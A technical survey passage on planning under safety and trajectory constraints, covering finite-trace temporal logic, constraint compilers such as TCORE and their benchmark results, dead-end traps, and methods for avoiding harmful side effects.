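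The distinction is less clear for plans because they are finite. After the last action, the robot has either been in D or it hasn't. De Giacomo and Vardi therefore consider the term "liveness" not quite appropriate on finite traces, because it normally refers to properties that no finite run can settle. The term is still useful for unfinished plans, because a partial plan that has not yet reached D has not permanently broken the rule.

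Some formulas also have different meanings on infinite and finite runs. On an infinite run, G F φ requires φ to hold infinitely often. On a finite run, it requires only that φ hold in the last state, as does F G φ. A modeller who writes G F (at charger) for a patrol robot may therefore get a plan that visits the charger only once, at the end.

Deadlines are also classified differently on endless runs and finite plans. On endless runs, `(within 3 (in c))` is a safety property because nothing can repair a missed deadline. A finished plan of one action that never reaches C also violates the rule, but adding two more actions could satisfy it. The rule is therefore not a safety property as Bonassi, De Giacomo and colleagues (2024) define the term in *Shielded FOND*, where every extension of a violating trajectory must also violate the rule. The safety properties under this definition are exactly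 those that can be written as a pure-past formula that must hold after every step.

### What a monitor can enforce and a planner can add

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved that a monitor that can only observe a running program and halt it can enforce only safety properties. If a rule is not a safety property, it forbids some run whose every finite beginning could still turn into an allowed run. No point in that run shows that the rule must be broken, so the monitor never halts it. The monitor cannot enforce some safety properties either, because it must be able to prevent the step that breaks the rule. For instance, it cannot enforce a limit on how long someone waits, because it cannot stop time from passing.

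Halting the robot because it has not yet visited D would prevent it from ever doing so. A planner can enforce this rule because it chooses the whole trajectory before the first action and can reject any complete plan that leaves out D. Looking ahead also helps with safety properties. Suppose someone has locked the door between C and E, and the robot must again go to C and return to A. Its only way back is through B, where its signature is no longer valid. A monitor would let the robot go to C and then halt it there, whereas a planner can determine before the first move that the task has no valid plan.

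The planner's liveness guarantee holds only if the robot finishes the plan. If the battery dies after two moves, the robot may never reach D, but it will not have violated any safety property, because every prefix of a safe trajectory is also safe.

### Actions with several possible outcomes

If washing sometimes fails and leaves the robot dirty, a fixed sequence of actions is no longer enough. The planner has to find a strategy that chooses each action based on what has happened so far. Researchers call this fully observable nondeterministic (FOND) planning because the robot sees the result of each action but cannot choose it.

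A strategy is a strong solution if every execution ends and satisfies the goal. It is a strong-cyclic solution if every fair execution does. Roughly, an execution is fair if any action the robot keeps repeating eventually produces each of its possible outcomes. The detour through D and E is a strong solution. "Wash until clean, then go through B" is only strong-cyclic, because washing could fail forever.

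De Giacomo and Rubin find strong solutions by working backwards. They start with the pairs of world state and mode that count as success, and repeatedly add every pair from which some action leads into the set under all its outcomes. With the crate bound for C and the ban on being dirty in B, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The robot has succeeded if it is in C.
2. One action away are E, and B if the robot is clean.
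3. Two actions away are D, and A if the robot is clean.
4. Three actions away is A with a dirty robot, which can go to D. This is the initial state, so a strong solution exists.

If the door between E and C is locked, the dirty robot in A can make progress only by washing. Washing can leave it in the same state, which is outside the set, so the initial state is never added. There is therefore no strong solution, but there is still a strong-cyclic one.

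A strong-cyclic strategy relies on fairness only to reach the goal. If an unfair execution broke a safety property, it would do so after finitely many steps, and continuing fairly from that point would produce a fair execution that also breaks the property, which the strategy rules out. Provided the model lists every outcome, the robot may therefore stay at the washbasin forever, but it will never enter the laboratory dirty.

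For other temporal goals, the exact meaning of "fair" matters. In *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains*, Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2019) describe what amounts to a robot in a middle room whose only action takes it to the left or the right room, after which it returns. The goal is to visit the left room twice in a row. This happens with probability 1 if the outcomes are random, but never if they strictly alternate, even though both then occur infinitely often. Aminof and colleagues found that several published algorithms, including the one by De Giacomo and Rubin, are correct only for random outcomes.

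Fairness is an assumption about the world, not a demand on the plan. The vocabulary can obscure this, because Bonet, De Giacomo and colleagues (2019) also call such assumptions "trajectory constraints" in *Generalized Planning*.

### What the complexity results mean

The known worst-case results are as follows. EXPTIME stands for problems solvable in exponential time, and 2EXPTIME for those solvable in doubly exponential time.

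| | Final-state goal | Pure-past rule | LTLf rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One outcome per action | PSPACE | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Several outcomes, as the domain grows | EXPTIME | EXPTIME | EXPTIME |
| Several outcomes, as the goal or rule grows | polynomial | EXPTIME | 2EXPTIME |

The first row follows from a translation by De Giacomo and Vardi that turns an entire planning problem into one LTLf formula, which is satisfiable exactly when a plan exists. A trajectory rule is one more condition in that formula, so adding rules to a classical problem does not move it into a harder complexity class, though the worst cases were already intractable.

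When actions can have several outcomes, exponential time is unavoidable in the worst case, and each additional fluent can double the work. The doubly exponential bound grows much faster, because adding one to *n* in 2^(2ⁿ) squares the result. A better algorithm would not remove it, because the strategy itself may need that much memory, as De Giacomo and Rubin show. Their proof of the bound for fair environments wrongly assumed that no execution returns to an earlier state. A strategy for a trajectory rule may have to do so, just as the accepted register plan passes through A three times. Aminof and colleagues supplied a correct proof of the same bound.

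Safety rules used in practice rarely resemble the example with the codes. De Giacomo and Rubin point out that the rules common in business process modelling combine patterns that have very small deterministic automata. The register rule needs only three modes. A single rule of this size at most triples the number of pairs to search. Large collections of rules are more of a concern, because twenty independent rules with three modes each have about 3.5 billion combinations of modes, though a planner may encounter only a small fraction of them.

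## How planners enforce trajectory constraints

A planner can enforce the laboratory rule by pruning. TLPlan, for example, searches forwards from the initial state and discards every state in which a dirty robot is in B. Pruning is easy to add to an existing planner, but it does not guide the search. Most planners choose which state to explore next with a heuristic, an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. One common heuristic counts the steps in a simplified problem where actions never make anything false. When the dirty robot is in A, this estimate is two steps, for the route through B, although every plan that obeys the rule has at least three.

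Some planners handle constraints natively, by accounting for them in their heuristics or in how they divide up the problem. The alternative is to compile the constraints away by turning them into ordinary preconditions, effects and goals, and then give the result to any classical planner. After compilation, the heuristic value for the dirty robot rises to three, because moving into B now requires a clean robot. This approach also benefits from every later improvement in classical planners.

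The distinction between native handling and compilation is not sharp. Bonassi and colleagues count the planner MIPS-XXL as native, whereas Percassi and Gerevini (2019), in *On Compiling Away PDDL3 Soft Trajectory Constraints without Using Automata*, describe how it turns automata into additional planning operators. Their own compiler handles preferences without automata. It gives each preference a dummy goal, which the planner can achieve at the end of the plan either without penalty, if the plan satisfied the preference, or by incurring the penalty. Bonassi and colleagues adapted this approach to hard constraints in a compiler called TCORE.

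### Regressing a rule through an action

A trajectory constraint concerns the state after an action, but a precondition concerns the state before it. TCORE translates one into the other with an operation called regression. For a formula φ and an action *a*, the regression R(φ, *a*) is the condition that has to hold before *a* for φ to hold afterwards. To compute it, TCORE replaces every fluent *f* in φ with

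Γ_f(*a*) ∨ (*f* ∧ ¬Γ_¬f(*a*)).

Here Γ_f(*a*) is the condition under which *a* makes *f* true, and Γ_¬f(*a*) is the condition under which *a* makes it false. If the action always has the effect, the condition is "true", and if it never does, the condition is "false". So *f* holds after the action if the action makes it true or, by the frame assumption, if it already held and the action does not make it false.

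If the forbidden condition is "in B and dirty", the move from A to B makes "in B" true, so that part regresses to "true". The move does not affect "dirty", so the whole condition regresses to "dirty", and the move breaks the rule exactly when the robot is dirty. The move from B to C makes "in B" false, so the condition regresses to "false" and the move can never break the rule. The move from D to E affects neither fluent and leaves the condition unchanged.

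### What TCORE adds to the problem

TCORE starts by grounding the problem, which means writing out every action for every combination of objects. This gives eleven actions for the building: ten moves and washing in A. TCORE then treats the constraints in one of two ways.

TCORE treats `always`, `at-most-once` and `sometime-before` as invariant constraints. These are safety properties, and TCORE blocks any action that would violate one. The landmark constraints, `sometime` and `sometime-after`, are liveness properties, which a plan has to satisfy at some point. For these, TCORE records whether the requirement is met and adds that record to the goal.

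The records are additional fluents called monitoring atoms. The atom seen_ψ means that ψ has been true at some time, and hold_c means that the landmark constraint *c* is satisfied so far. For each action *a*, TCORE makes these additions:

| Constraint | New precondition of *a* | New effects of *a* | New goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(always φ)` | R(φ, *a*) | | |
| `(at-most-once φ)` | not (R(φ, *a*) and seen_φ and ¬φ) | if R(φ, *a*), then seen_φ | |
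| `(sometime-before φ ψ)` | if R(φ, *a*), then seen_ψ | if R(ψ, *a*), then seen_ψ | |
| `(sometime φ)` | | if R(φ, *a*), then hold_c | hold_c |
| `(sometime-after φ ψ)` | | if R(φ, *a*) and not R(ψ, *a*), then not hold_c; if R(ψ, *a*), then hold_c | hold_c |

TCORE also sets the monitoring atoms that are already true in the initial state and reports the problem as unsolvable if that state breaks an invariant constraint. When regression shows that an action does not affect a formula, TCORE leaves out the corresponding addition to that action.

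With the sterile-room rule and the original register rule, under which the robot must visit D before B, few of the building's actions change:

| Action | Added for the sterile-room rule | Added for the register rule |
|---|---|---|
| A to B, C to B | precondition: not dirty | precondition: seen_D |
| A to D, E to D | nothing | effect: seen_D |
| the other six moves, washing | nothing | nothing |

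In the initial state of the compiled problem, the planner can only wash or move to D. It does not need to support trajectory constraints for this restriction to hold.

If the model also includes the action for repairing a leaking pump, TCORE handles the case that a hand-written precondition on `move` misses. Regressing the forbidden condition through the repair action gives "in B", so TCORE adds the precondition "not in B" to that action.

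Suppose a landmark constraint requires a robot that has been in D to be clean then or later, written `(sometime-after (in d) (not (dirty)))`. At the start, hold_c is true because the robot is not in D. It becomes false if the robot enters D dirty, and true again when the robot washes. A plan that goes through D and E to C without washing is executable, but it ends with hold_c false and so does not satisfy the new goal.

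Bonassi and colleagues prove that the compiled problem has a plan exactly when the original problem does. The proof relies on the new effects changing only monitoring atoms, so that the robot and the building behave as before. If a plan obeys the constraints, regression guarantees that no new precondition blocks it, and every hold_c is true at the end. Conversely, if a plan broke an invariant constraint, the action responsible would have been unavailable, and if it left a landmark constraint unmet, the corresponding hold_c would be false at the end. TCORE can compile only these five operators, so the rule that a signature lapses after each visit to C needs a compiler for full LTLf.

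### TCORE against five other systems

Bonassi and colleagues compared TCORE with two automaton compilers, LTL-E and LTL-P, and with three planners that they class as native: OPTIC, MIPS-XXL and SGPlan, which splits a problem into subproblems. LTL-E, by Baier and McIlraith, can produce exponentially large problems. LTL-P, by Torres and Baier, keeps the compiled problem polynomial in size but inserts bookkeeping actions between the real ones. The classical planner LAMA solved the problems produced by TCORE, LTL-E and LTL-P.

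The test problems came from five domains of the 2006 planning competition. The originals contained only preferences, so Bonassi and colleagues ran several planners on them, picked up to five of the resulting plans for each problem, and turned the preferences that each plan satisfied into hard constraints. This gave 416 problems, all of them solvable. Each system had 1,800 seconds and 8 GB of memory per problem, and solved the following numbers:

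| Domain (problems) | TCORE | LTL-E | OPTIC | MIPS-XXL | SGPlan | LTL-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rovers (94) | 92 | 35 | 33 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| TPP (98) | 22 | 58 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trucks (79) | 78 | 41 | 67 | 29 | 35 | 0 |
| Openstacks (90) | 88 | 78 | 89 | 89 | 0 | 10 |
| Storage (55) | 31 | 23 | 30 | 13 | 14 | 8 |
| Total (416) | 311 | 235 | 228 | 143 | 50 | 19 |

TCORE's lead over the native planners comes mostly from problems with landmark constraints, on which OPTIC and SGPlan did poorly. Both did better where all the constraints were invariant. In Openstacks, one such domain, OPTIC solved one more problem than TCORE. OPTIC was also generally faster on the problems it could solve, because compilation takes time.

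TCORE did poorly in TPP, where trucks buy goods at markets, because of grounding. On several problems it ran out of time or memory while still writing out the actions, before it had compiled any constraints. The number of actions can grow quickly, as with the freight company's 45 million loading actions. LTL-E compiles the original action descriptions with their variables, and it solved 58 of the 98 TPP problems, compared with 22 for TCORE.

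### Compiling without grounding

In November 2025, Mantenoglou and colleagues presented two compilers that keep the variables. The first, LiftedTCORE, works like TCORE but regresses formulas through whole action schemas. After `move ?x ?y`, the robot is in B if ?y is B, or if it was already in B and ?x is not B. This gives `move` a single new precondition that covers all ten moves. The second part of the condition can never be true, because the robot always leaves the room it is in, but LiftedTCORE keeps it, and superfluous parts like this can make its formulas long.

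Their other compiler, LCC, does not use regression. It adds the same preconditions to every action and checks each state one step late. A dirty robot could enter B, but would then have no available action. Since no later action checks a plan's last state, LCC requires every plan to end with a special action, `fin`, which has the same preconditions.

Mantenoglou and colleagues tested the compilers on 280 new problems from the seven domains of the 2023 planning competition, again with LAMA, 1,800 seconds and 8 GB:

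| | LCC | TCORE | LiftedTCORE | LTL-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved (of 280) | 246 | 245 | 238 | 158 |
| Average number of compiled actions | 8 | 21,000 | 7 | not reported |
| Average compilation time in seconds | 0.003 | 4.5 to 6.0 | 0.02 to 0.08 | not reported |

LTL-C is based on the same work by Baier and McIlraith as LTL-E. Its total is low partly because it does not support a kind of effect used in two of the domains. Of the 200 problems in the other domains, it solved 158, while LCC and TCORE each solved 173 and LiftedTCORE solved 165.

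Making the compiled problems much smaller hardly raised the number solved, because LAMA still grounds them before it searches. Some planners work without grounding, but they have limited support for the complicated preconditions and conditional effects that these compilers produce.

LCC's delayed check can lead to much more search. In one domain, with constraints that contained quantifiers, LAMA expanded an average of 408,214 search nodes on LCC's output and only 224 on LiftedTCORE's. Planning was faster with LiftedTCORE in 161 of the 234 problems that LAMA solved with both.

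The ranking was very different on four of the five domains from 2021, where a problem can have hundreds of constraints. TCORE solved 227 problems, LTL-C 161, LCC 49 and LiftedTCORE 39, although a software incompatibility kept both new compilers out of the Storage domain. A lifted compiler must add every constraint that could concern any instance of an action to that action's schema, whereas after grounding, each concrete action receives only the few constraints that concern it. Lifted compilation is therefore most useful when a problem has many objects and few constraints.

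### Robots that generate objects while planning

Grounding in advance is impossible for some robots. In task and motion planning, a program chooses the robot's actions and also the grasps, positions and paths needed to carry them out. Programs called streams generate these geometric objects during the search, so the planner has no complete list of objects at the start.

In *When Automata Meet Streams*, Zaman and Neary (2026) compile LTLf rules into such problems. Their method, SAM-TD, translates each rule into an automaton and regresses the conditions for changing mode through the action schemas. Each action then updates the automata through its own effects, with no bookkeeping actions in between. An additional fluent, the validity token, is true at the start and required in the goal. An action that irreparably breaks a rule deletes the token, and no action can restore it.

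In the building, a dirty robot could still move into B, but the move would delete the token and make the goal unreachable. A heuristic that ignores deletions detects this immediately, because the token is missing and no action adds it. The planner can therefore drop the branch before computing grasps and paths for it.

Zaman and Neary compared this with blocking forbidden actions through preconditions, as TCORE does. The planner Fast Downward splits a precondition that contains alternatives into separate copies of the action. If each of *m* rules adds a condition with *d* alternatives, one action can turn into *d*ᵐ copies, or 32,768 for fifteen rules with two alternatives each. In two of their three robot environments, blocking used up the planning time with only a few rules. In the third, blocking ran out of its 3 GiB of memory at fifteen rules, before planning began. With the token, each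 rule added about 30 to 80 milliseconds of compilation time, and Fast Downward's grounding took up most of the total time.

On thirty ordinary planning problems without streams, SAM-TD and TCORE each solved all thirty, while LiftedTCORE and LCC each solved 22. However, SAM-TD's rules can refer only to the symbolic part of the state, not to the generated geometry. To keep a block out of a danger zone, the modeller needs a fluent such as "in danger" and must ensure that the model sets it for every path through the zone.

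### Traps

For simple rules, pruning can do better than compilation. In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) studied rules that forbid a condition φ in every state. They compared pruning with three compilations on 573 solvable problems, allowing 30 minutes and 4 GB for each. When any valid plan was acceptable, pruning solved 271 problems. Defining φ as a derived fluent solved 152, an automaton compilation solved 93, and adding "not φ" to every action's precondition solved 43. Many of the avoid conditions were long lists of forbidden combinations, and the planner's translator could need exponentially many alternatives to negate such a list. The study did not test TCORE, which leaves actions that cannot affect φ unchanged.

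Pruning still checks only the state that the planner has just generated. Suppose the robot can now go from D to E but not back, and E's only exit leads into B, the laboratory. No rule forbids the dirty robot from entering E, so the planner keeps that state. But the washbasin is in A, so the robot can't get clean before it enters the laboratory, and every route from E to C therefore breaks a rule.

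A planner that reaches this state during its search can backtrack and find the plan of washing and then going through B. A robot that checks only the next state before acting enters E and gets stuck, because it cannot backtrack.

Such dead ends can take even the planner a long time to search. If E has ten lamps that the robot can switch on and off, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states with a dirty robot in E, one for each setting of the lamps. The planner may search all of them before it stops searching there.

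Lipovetzky, Muise and Geffner (2016), in *Traps, Invariants, and Dead-Ends*, define a trap as a condition that, once true, remains true in every state the agent can reach. If it also excludes the goal, all its states are dead ends. Steinmetz and colleagues adapt the idea to avoid conditions. A set of states T is a φ-trap if

- every goal state in T satisfies φ, and
- every transition out of T starts or ends in a state that satisfies φ.

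Any plan that starts from a state in T must therefore violate the avoid condition to reach the goal. The 1,024 states with a dirty robot in E form a φ-trap. None of them is a goal state, switching a lamp leads to another state in the set, and the only way out leads to a state with a dirty robot in B. Once a planner has identified this trap, it can discard any of these states as soon as it generates them.

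### Learning traps from failed search

Steinmetz and colleagues let the planner learn traps during its search, starting with φ as the only known trap. When the planner has explored a group of states and pruned everything that leads out of it, the group is a dead end. The planner then looks for a short description that covers these states and others it has not visited.

For the dirty robot in E, this works as follows:

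1. The planner picks a fact that conflicts with the goal, in this case "in E".
2. It checks whether "in E" alone describes a trap. It does not, because a clean robot could move into B without breaking the rule.
3. It adds another fact from the explored state. If it adds "dirty", the only exit leads to a forbidden state.
4. No action now leads out of the described set without violating φ, so the planner stores "in E and dirty" as a trap.

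The description leaves out the lamps, so it applies to all their settings, including any that the planner has not tried. If the planner had added "lamp 3 is on" before "dirty", the trap would still be correct but would cover only half as many states.

A planner can also compute traps before the search. It starts with all combinations of, for example, two facts and repeatedly deletes those that are compatible with the goal or from which an action leads out of the remaining set without violating φ. The remaining combinations describe a trap. Steinmetz and colleagues obtained good results by computing traps of two facts first and then learning more during the search.

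On the 573 solvable problems, this combination solved 279, only eight more than plain pruning. In three of the ten domains there was nothing to predict, because every state that made breaking the rule unavoidable already broke it. The combination helped much more on 290 problems where no plan could satisfy the rule, proving 139 of them unsolvable, compared with 83 for pruning alone. In one set of twenty cave-diving problems, hiring one diver can rule out hiring another. Steinmetz and colleagues arranged these exclusions in a circle to make the problems unsolvable. Pruning alone proved seven of them unsolvable, while traps of two facts were enough to prove all twenty.

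A proof that no safe plan exists is useful because it shows the operator that the task and the safety rule conflict. If the planner runs out of time instead, the operator cannot tell whether a safe plan exists.

### When standing still is unsafe

The dirty robot in E cannot make its delivery, but the laboratory stays clean as long as the robot does not move, because classical planning assumes that nothing changes unless the plan changes it. If a conveyor belt in E carried the robot into B, the robot would break the rule even if it did nothing.

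Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, call a state unsafe if no strategy starting there can guarantee that the agent will avoid the forbidden states. One algorithm finds unsafe states by working backwards. It marks the forbidden states as unsafe, then repeatedly marks any state in which every action could lead to a marked one. Its running time grows only linearly with the size of the state space, but in practice there are often too many unsafe states to mark. Schmalz and Jain therefore developed a faster method that starts from an existing strategy and repairs it.

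For the dirty robot in E, the result depends on whether the model includes waiting. If moving to B is the only action, the algorithm marks the state as unsafe. If the robot can also wait in E, the state is safe even though the robot can never complete its task. Schmalz and Jain add such a waiting action to goal states and other states where a run may end. With the conveyor belt, waiting also leads to B, so the state is unsafe. A dirty robot in D is still safe, because it can go back to A and wash.

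Chrpa, Gemrot and Pilát (2020), in *Planning and Acting with Non-Deterministic Events*, study worlds in which outside events can occur after each action. In one example, a robot collects objects from platforms, some of which shrink and eventually disappear, destroying any robot on them. In another, an underwater vehicle takes samples while ships pass by, and a ship can destroy the vehicle if it stays where it is. They call a state safe if the goal stays reachable whatever events occur while the agent does nothing. Under this definition, being trapped in E is unsafe even without the conveyor belt, because the robot can no longer reach its goal.

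Considering every possible course of events is impractical, since ten independent events can occur in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations after a single action. Chrpa and colleagues' planner instead tracks which fluents events could have made true and which they could have made false. It uses an action only if no possible event could have made its precondition false. This cautious approach misses some plans that would work, and the uncertainty grows with each step. The planner therefore looks for short sequences of actions from one safe state to the next, and the robot replans only in safe states.

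## Rules against harm and side effects

The ban on dirt in room B protects the laboratory because a modeller thought to include it. On its way to C, the robot might unplug a freezer to get past the cable or leave a fire door open, and no modeller can list every such state in advance. People usually give each other a more general instruction, such as "leave things as you found them."

In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) tried to turn a rule against harm into constraints for a planner. They describe two agents that achieve their goals but cause harm. A construction robot fills a pothole but leaves a steam roller and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. A software agent that has to bring disk use below 90% deletes irreplaceable LaTeX files without a backup. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers now study the same problem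 in language-model agents, though mostly when evaluating them.

Weld and Etzioni took from Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics the principle that avoiding harm comes before obeying orders. They preferred two simple constraints, `dont-disturb` and `restore`, to a utility function that scores every state. With a utility function, the planner would have to find the best plan rather than an acceptable one, which in the worst case means examining every plan.

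### Conditions the agent must not disturb

The constraint `dont-disturb(C)` protects a condition C, which may contain variables. Let W₀ be the initial state and W₁, …, Wₙ the states after each action. A plan satisfies the constraint if, for every way θ of replacing the variables with objects and every *j* from 1 to *n*,

if Cθ holds in W₀, then Cθ holds in Wⱼ.

Suppose C requires all of Gore's files to be read-protected, but his `.plan` file is already readable. The agent can leave that file as it is, but it must not make any other file readable. Under PDDL3's `always`, the same requirement would make the problem unsolvable, because the initial state already violates it.

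An empty plan satisfies any set of `dont-disturb` constraints, so they never contradict one another, but they can rule out every plan that reaches the goal. A modeller can forbid changing any instance of P by protecting both P(x) and ¬P(x). Weld and Etzioni write this as a single constraint on P(x) ∧ ¬P(x), but under their definition that constraint forbids nothing, because no initial state satisfies a contradiction.

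`dont-disturb` might tolerate existing violations more than a modeller wants. If the robot starts out dirty in B, the constraint lets it leave, but also lets it come back into the laboratory still dirty. This is because the protected condition was false in W₀, so the constraint does not apply for the rest of the plan. To let the robot leave but not return dirty, a modeller could use the LTLf rule G(C → G C), which requires C to stay true once it is true.

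### Four responses to a threatened violation

Weld and Etzioni's planner checks each action before adding it to the plan. For every effect and every constraint, it computes the condition under which the effect would break the constraint. If the constraint protects "P or Q" and the effect makes P false, that condition is ¬Q.

For the disk-cleaning agent, the constraint is

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file)),

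which means that a file must not disappear unless it is on tape. The agent considers the action `rm paper.tex`, which deletes the file. This would break the constraint if the tape has no copy of `paper.tex`. The planner has four possible responses:

| Response | When the planner can use it | For `rm paper.tex` |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | the effect was already true in the initial state | no, because the file existed |
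| Confront | the effect occurs only under some condition, which the planner can make false beforehand | no, because `rm` always deletes the file |
| Evade | the planner can ensure that the constraint still holds after the action | yes, by copying the file to tape first |
| Refuse | always | yes, by looking for another way to free space |

Evasion uses regression, as TCORE does. Since `rm` does not affect the tape, a copy must already be on the tape before the deletion, so the planner adds this as a new subgoal. If the agent has no tape and can only free space by deleting unsaved files, it does not carry out the order.

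Confrontation would work when the paycheck is in the briefcase. Moving the briefcase moves the paycheck only if the paycheck is inside, so a planner that must not disturb the condition "the paycheck is at home" can take the paycheck out first.

Each check is fast, taking time proportional to the number of effects times the length of the constraint. Weld and Etzioni found it harder to say how the constraints affect the search as a whole. Refusing actions leaves fewer options to explore, but the planner may have to search much deeper for a safe plan, or may never stop.

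### Cleaning up afterwards

Some changes are acceptable as long as the agent reverses them. An agent that searches old mail may need to decompress files, and it should compress them again when it has finished. The constraint `restore(C)` therefore concerns only the last state. For a goal G, a plan satisfies it if, for every θ,

if Cθ holds in W₀, then Cθ holds in Wₙ or G implies ¬Cθ.

The last part exempts changes that the goal itself demands. Weld and Etzioni rank `dont-disturb` above the goal, and the goal above `restore`. An agent should therefore refuse an order that it can carry out only by destroying unsaved files, but not one that leaves a file uncompressed.

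Weld and Etzioni's planner first finds a safe plan for the goal, then adds a cleanup goal for each change it should reverse, and drops any cleanup goal it cannot achieve. If one action reaches the goal but leaves a permanent mess and another reaches it without leaving any, the planner may choose the first and never go back to try the second. Weld and Etzioni did not encounter this problem in the cases they investigated, which they attribute partly to most actions in software and kitchens being easy to undo.

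All of this relies on the assumptions of classical planning, including complete and correct information about the initial state, and on action descriptions that list every change explicitly. Weld and Etzioni were unsure whether their two constraints were the right way to represent harm. They also left open how to handle trade-offs without computationally demanding decision theory and, most importantly in their view, how to relax the assumptions of a static world and complete information.

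### Counting changes that nobody asked for

With `dont-disturb` and `restore`, someone still has to choose the conditions to protect. A planner can avoid this by treating every change outside the goal as undesirable. Klassen and colleagues define a fluent side effect as

- a fluent that is true at the end of the plan but was not true at the start and is not in the goal, or
- the negation of a fluent that was true at the start and is false at the end.

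A fluent-preserving plan has as few side effects as possible. To find one, Klassen and colleagues compile the problem into planning with costs. Once the goal holds, the planner can use a special action, `end`, after which no ordinary actions are allowed. It must then apply one of two bookkeeping actions to each fluent outside the goal. One costs 0 and requires the fluent to have its initial value, and the other costs 1 and requires it to have changed. The total cost is therefore the number of side effects, so a lowest-cost plan is fluent-preserving. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)* proves this.

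This measure works poorly in the five-room building. Whether the robot goes straight through B or round through D and E, the only side effect is that it is no longer in A. Washing first adds a second side effect, because the robot is no longer dirty. A fluent-preserving planner will therefore never wash the robot, and the measure does not favour the detour over the route through the laboratory.

The measure also ignores anything the plan reverses before it ends. Klassen and McIlraith, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*, give the example of someone who leaves the front door open while out buying groceries and locks it on returning. They suggest adding up the differences from the initial state over all later states, so that an open door counts for as long as it is open. This doesn't help in the laboratory case either. If the difference is the number of side effects in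 each state, the direct route scores 3, the detour 5 and washing first 6, largely because longer plans have more states to count.

### The Canadian wildlife example

Klassen and colleagues argue that whether a change is bad often depends on whom it affects. In their Canadian wildlife domain, a robot truck has to cross a grid to a factory, and it leaves oil on every cell it touches. Animals cannot enter oily cells, but a beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain.

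If the truck takes the direct route, the oil blocks all three animal goals. But the truck can clean at most three cells. If it chooses the right ones, the beaver can still reach the tree and the raccoon can still reach the fountain, so only one goal remains blocked. Keeping all three open would require cleaning a fourth cell.

A plan has a goal side effect if another agent could achieve some goal before the plan but not after it. It has a policy side effect if the other agent's existing way of choosing actions no longer leads to its goal. In the cleaning plan, the raccoon can still reach the fountain, but not by the path it had planned, so this is a policy side effect but not a goal side effect. In total, the plan has one goal side effect and two policy side effects. The modeller can weight each goal by its importance or by the probability that the other agent will pursue it next.

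To minimise goal side effects, the compiled problem makes the planner act for the animals too. When the truck reaches the factory, the planner saves a copy of the state. For each listed animal goal, it returns to the saved state and looks for a plan that lets the animal reach the goal. If it can't find one, it adds the goal's weight as a penalty. For policy side effects, it uses regression to check whether the animal's existing plan, or what remains of it, still works.

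The results for three of the twelve test problems show how little the number of changed fluents reveals about harm to others:

| Problem | Ordinary plan | Fluent-preserving plan | Goal-preserving plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian wildlife | 17 side effects, 3 blocked goals | 13 side effects, 3 blocked goals | 1 blocked goal |
| Floor painting | 6 side effects, 0 blocked goals | 2 side effects, 1 blocked goal | 0 blocked goals |
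| Storage | 14 side effects, 2 blocked goals | 10 side effects, 0 blocked goals | 0 blocked goals |

In the wildlife problem, the truck changed four fewer fluents, but this did not help any animals. In the floor-painting problem, minimising changes made it impossible to achieve a goal that was still achievable under the ordinary plan.

### The cost of avoiding side effects

Ordinary planning took about half a second on each of the twelve problems, while planning on the compiled versions took between 5 and 164 seconds. When Klassen and colleagues added two unused copies of every object in a storage problem, ordinary planning still took 0.4 seconds, but for fluent-preserving plans, compilation time rose from 0.9 to 50 seconds and planning time from 7 to 164. They attribute the longer compilation to naive grounding, which a better implementation could avoid. Still, a model meant to reveal side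 effects has to include many objects unrelated to the goal.

In *Planning with Minimal Disruption*, Pozanco, Morales and colleagues (2025) tested a similar compilation on a much larger set of 1,847 problems. They minimised a weighted sum of the plan's cost and the number of fluents that differ between the first and last states. A planner that guarantees the best solution solved 948 of the original problems but at most 138 of the compiled ones.

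An approximation that needs less computation penalizes each action immediately for every fluent it moves away from its initial value. This solved up to 893 problems, but it penalizes changes that the plan later reverses and can penalize the same change twice. It sometimes returned plans that changed more than the ordinary plans did.

On most of these benchmarks, the lowest-cost plan already changed as few fluents as the alternatives. One exception was a satellite problem, where increasing the plan cost from 9 to 12 reduced the number of changes from eight to three.

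### Broken eggs and welcome changes

A `dont-disturb` constraint on intact eggs forbids making an omelet, because that requires breaking eggs. A `restore` constraint allows the omelet because the goal takes priority, but it doesn't limit how many eggs the cook breaks. Weld and Etzioni suggest a third constraint, `min-consume`, which would require the agent to use as little of a resource as possible. They warn that the agent might have to examine every plan to find the one that uses the least.

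Minimising fluent side effects already does this, since breaking four eggs counts as more side effects than breaking three. But it treats an egg and an antique vase as equally important unless someone assigns weights. If the recipe needs three eggs and the kitchen has only three, every plan breaks them all. Klassen and McIlraith call such unavoidable changes necessary side effects. They suggest that if one is unsafe, the agent should perhaps not pursue the goal at all.

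The fluent count also penalises welcome changes, such as washing the robot. Counting goal side effects avoids this problem, because a clean robot does not stop anyone from doing anything. However, this method considers only whether a goal is still achievable, not how much harder it has become. If the lab's owners can mop the floor and then run their experiment, a dirty robot has not blocked their goal, even if mopping takes forty minutes. Klassen and colleagues mention that one could also count higher costs for the other agents.

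Someone also has to list the goals to preserve. This is often easier than listing every bad state, because many goals recur. For example, Klassen and McIlraith note that library visitors are likely to want to check out a book. But goals missing from the list are not protected, and Klassen and colleagues point out that a robot could disrupt them more in order to preserve the listed ones.

### Harm by omission

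Asimov's law also forbids a robot from letting someone come to harm through inaction. Weld and Etzioni consider extending their constraints to other people's actions, so that an agent would try to prevent anyone from deleting unsaved files. They expect users to find this extremely annoying. The agent does not know what people are trying to do and might tidy away their unfinished work. It might also neglect its own tasks to keep checking for dangers.

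In classical planning, nothing happens unless the agent acts, so the agent can leave an existing harm in place, but no new harm can arise from its inaction. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) therefore adds events that occur at set times. The modeller also gives each fact a moral value. In one of the paper's examples, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless the agent pulls a lever, which diverts it towards one other person.

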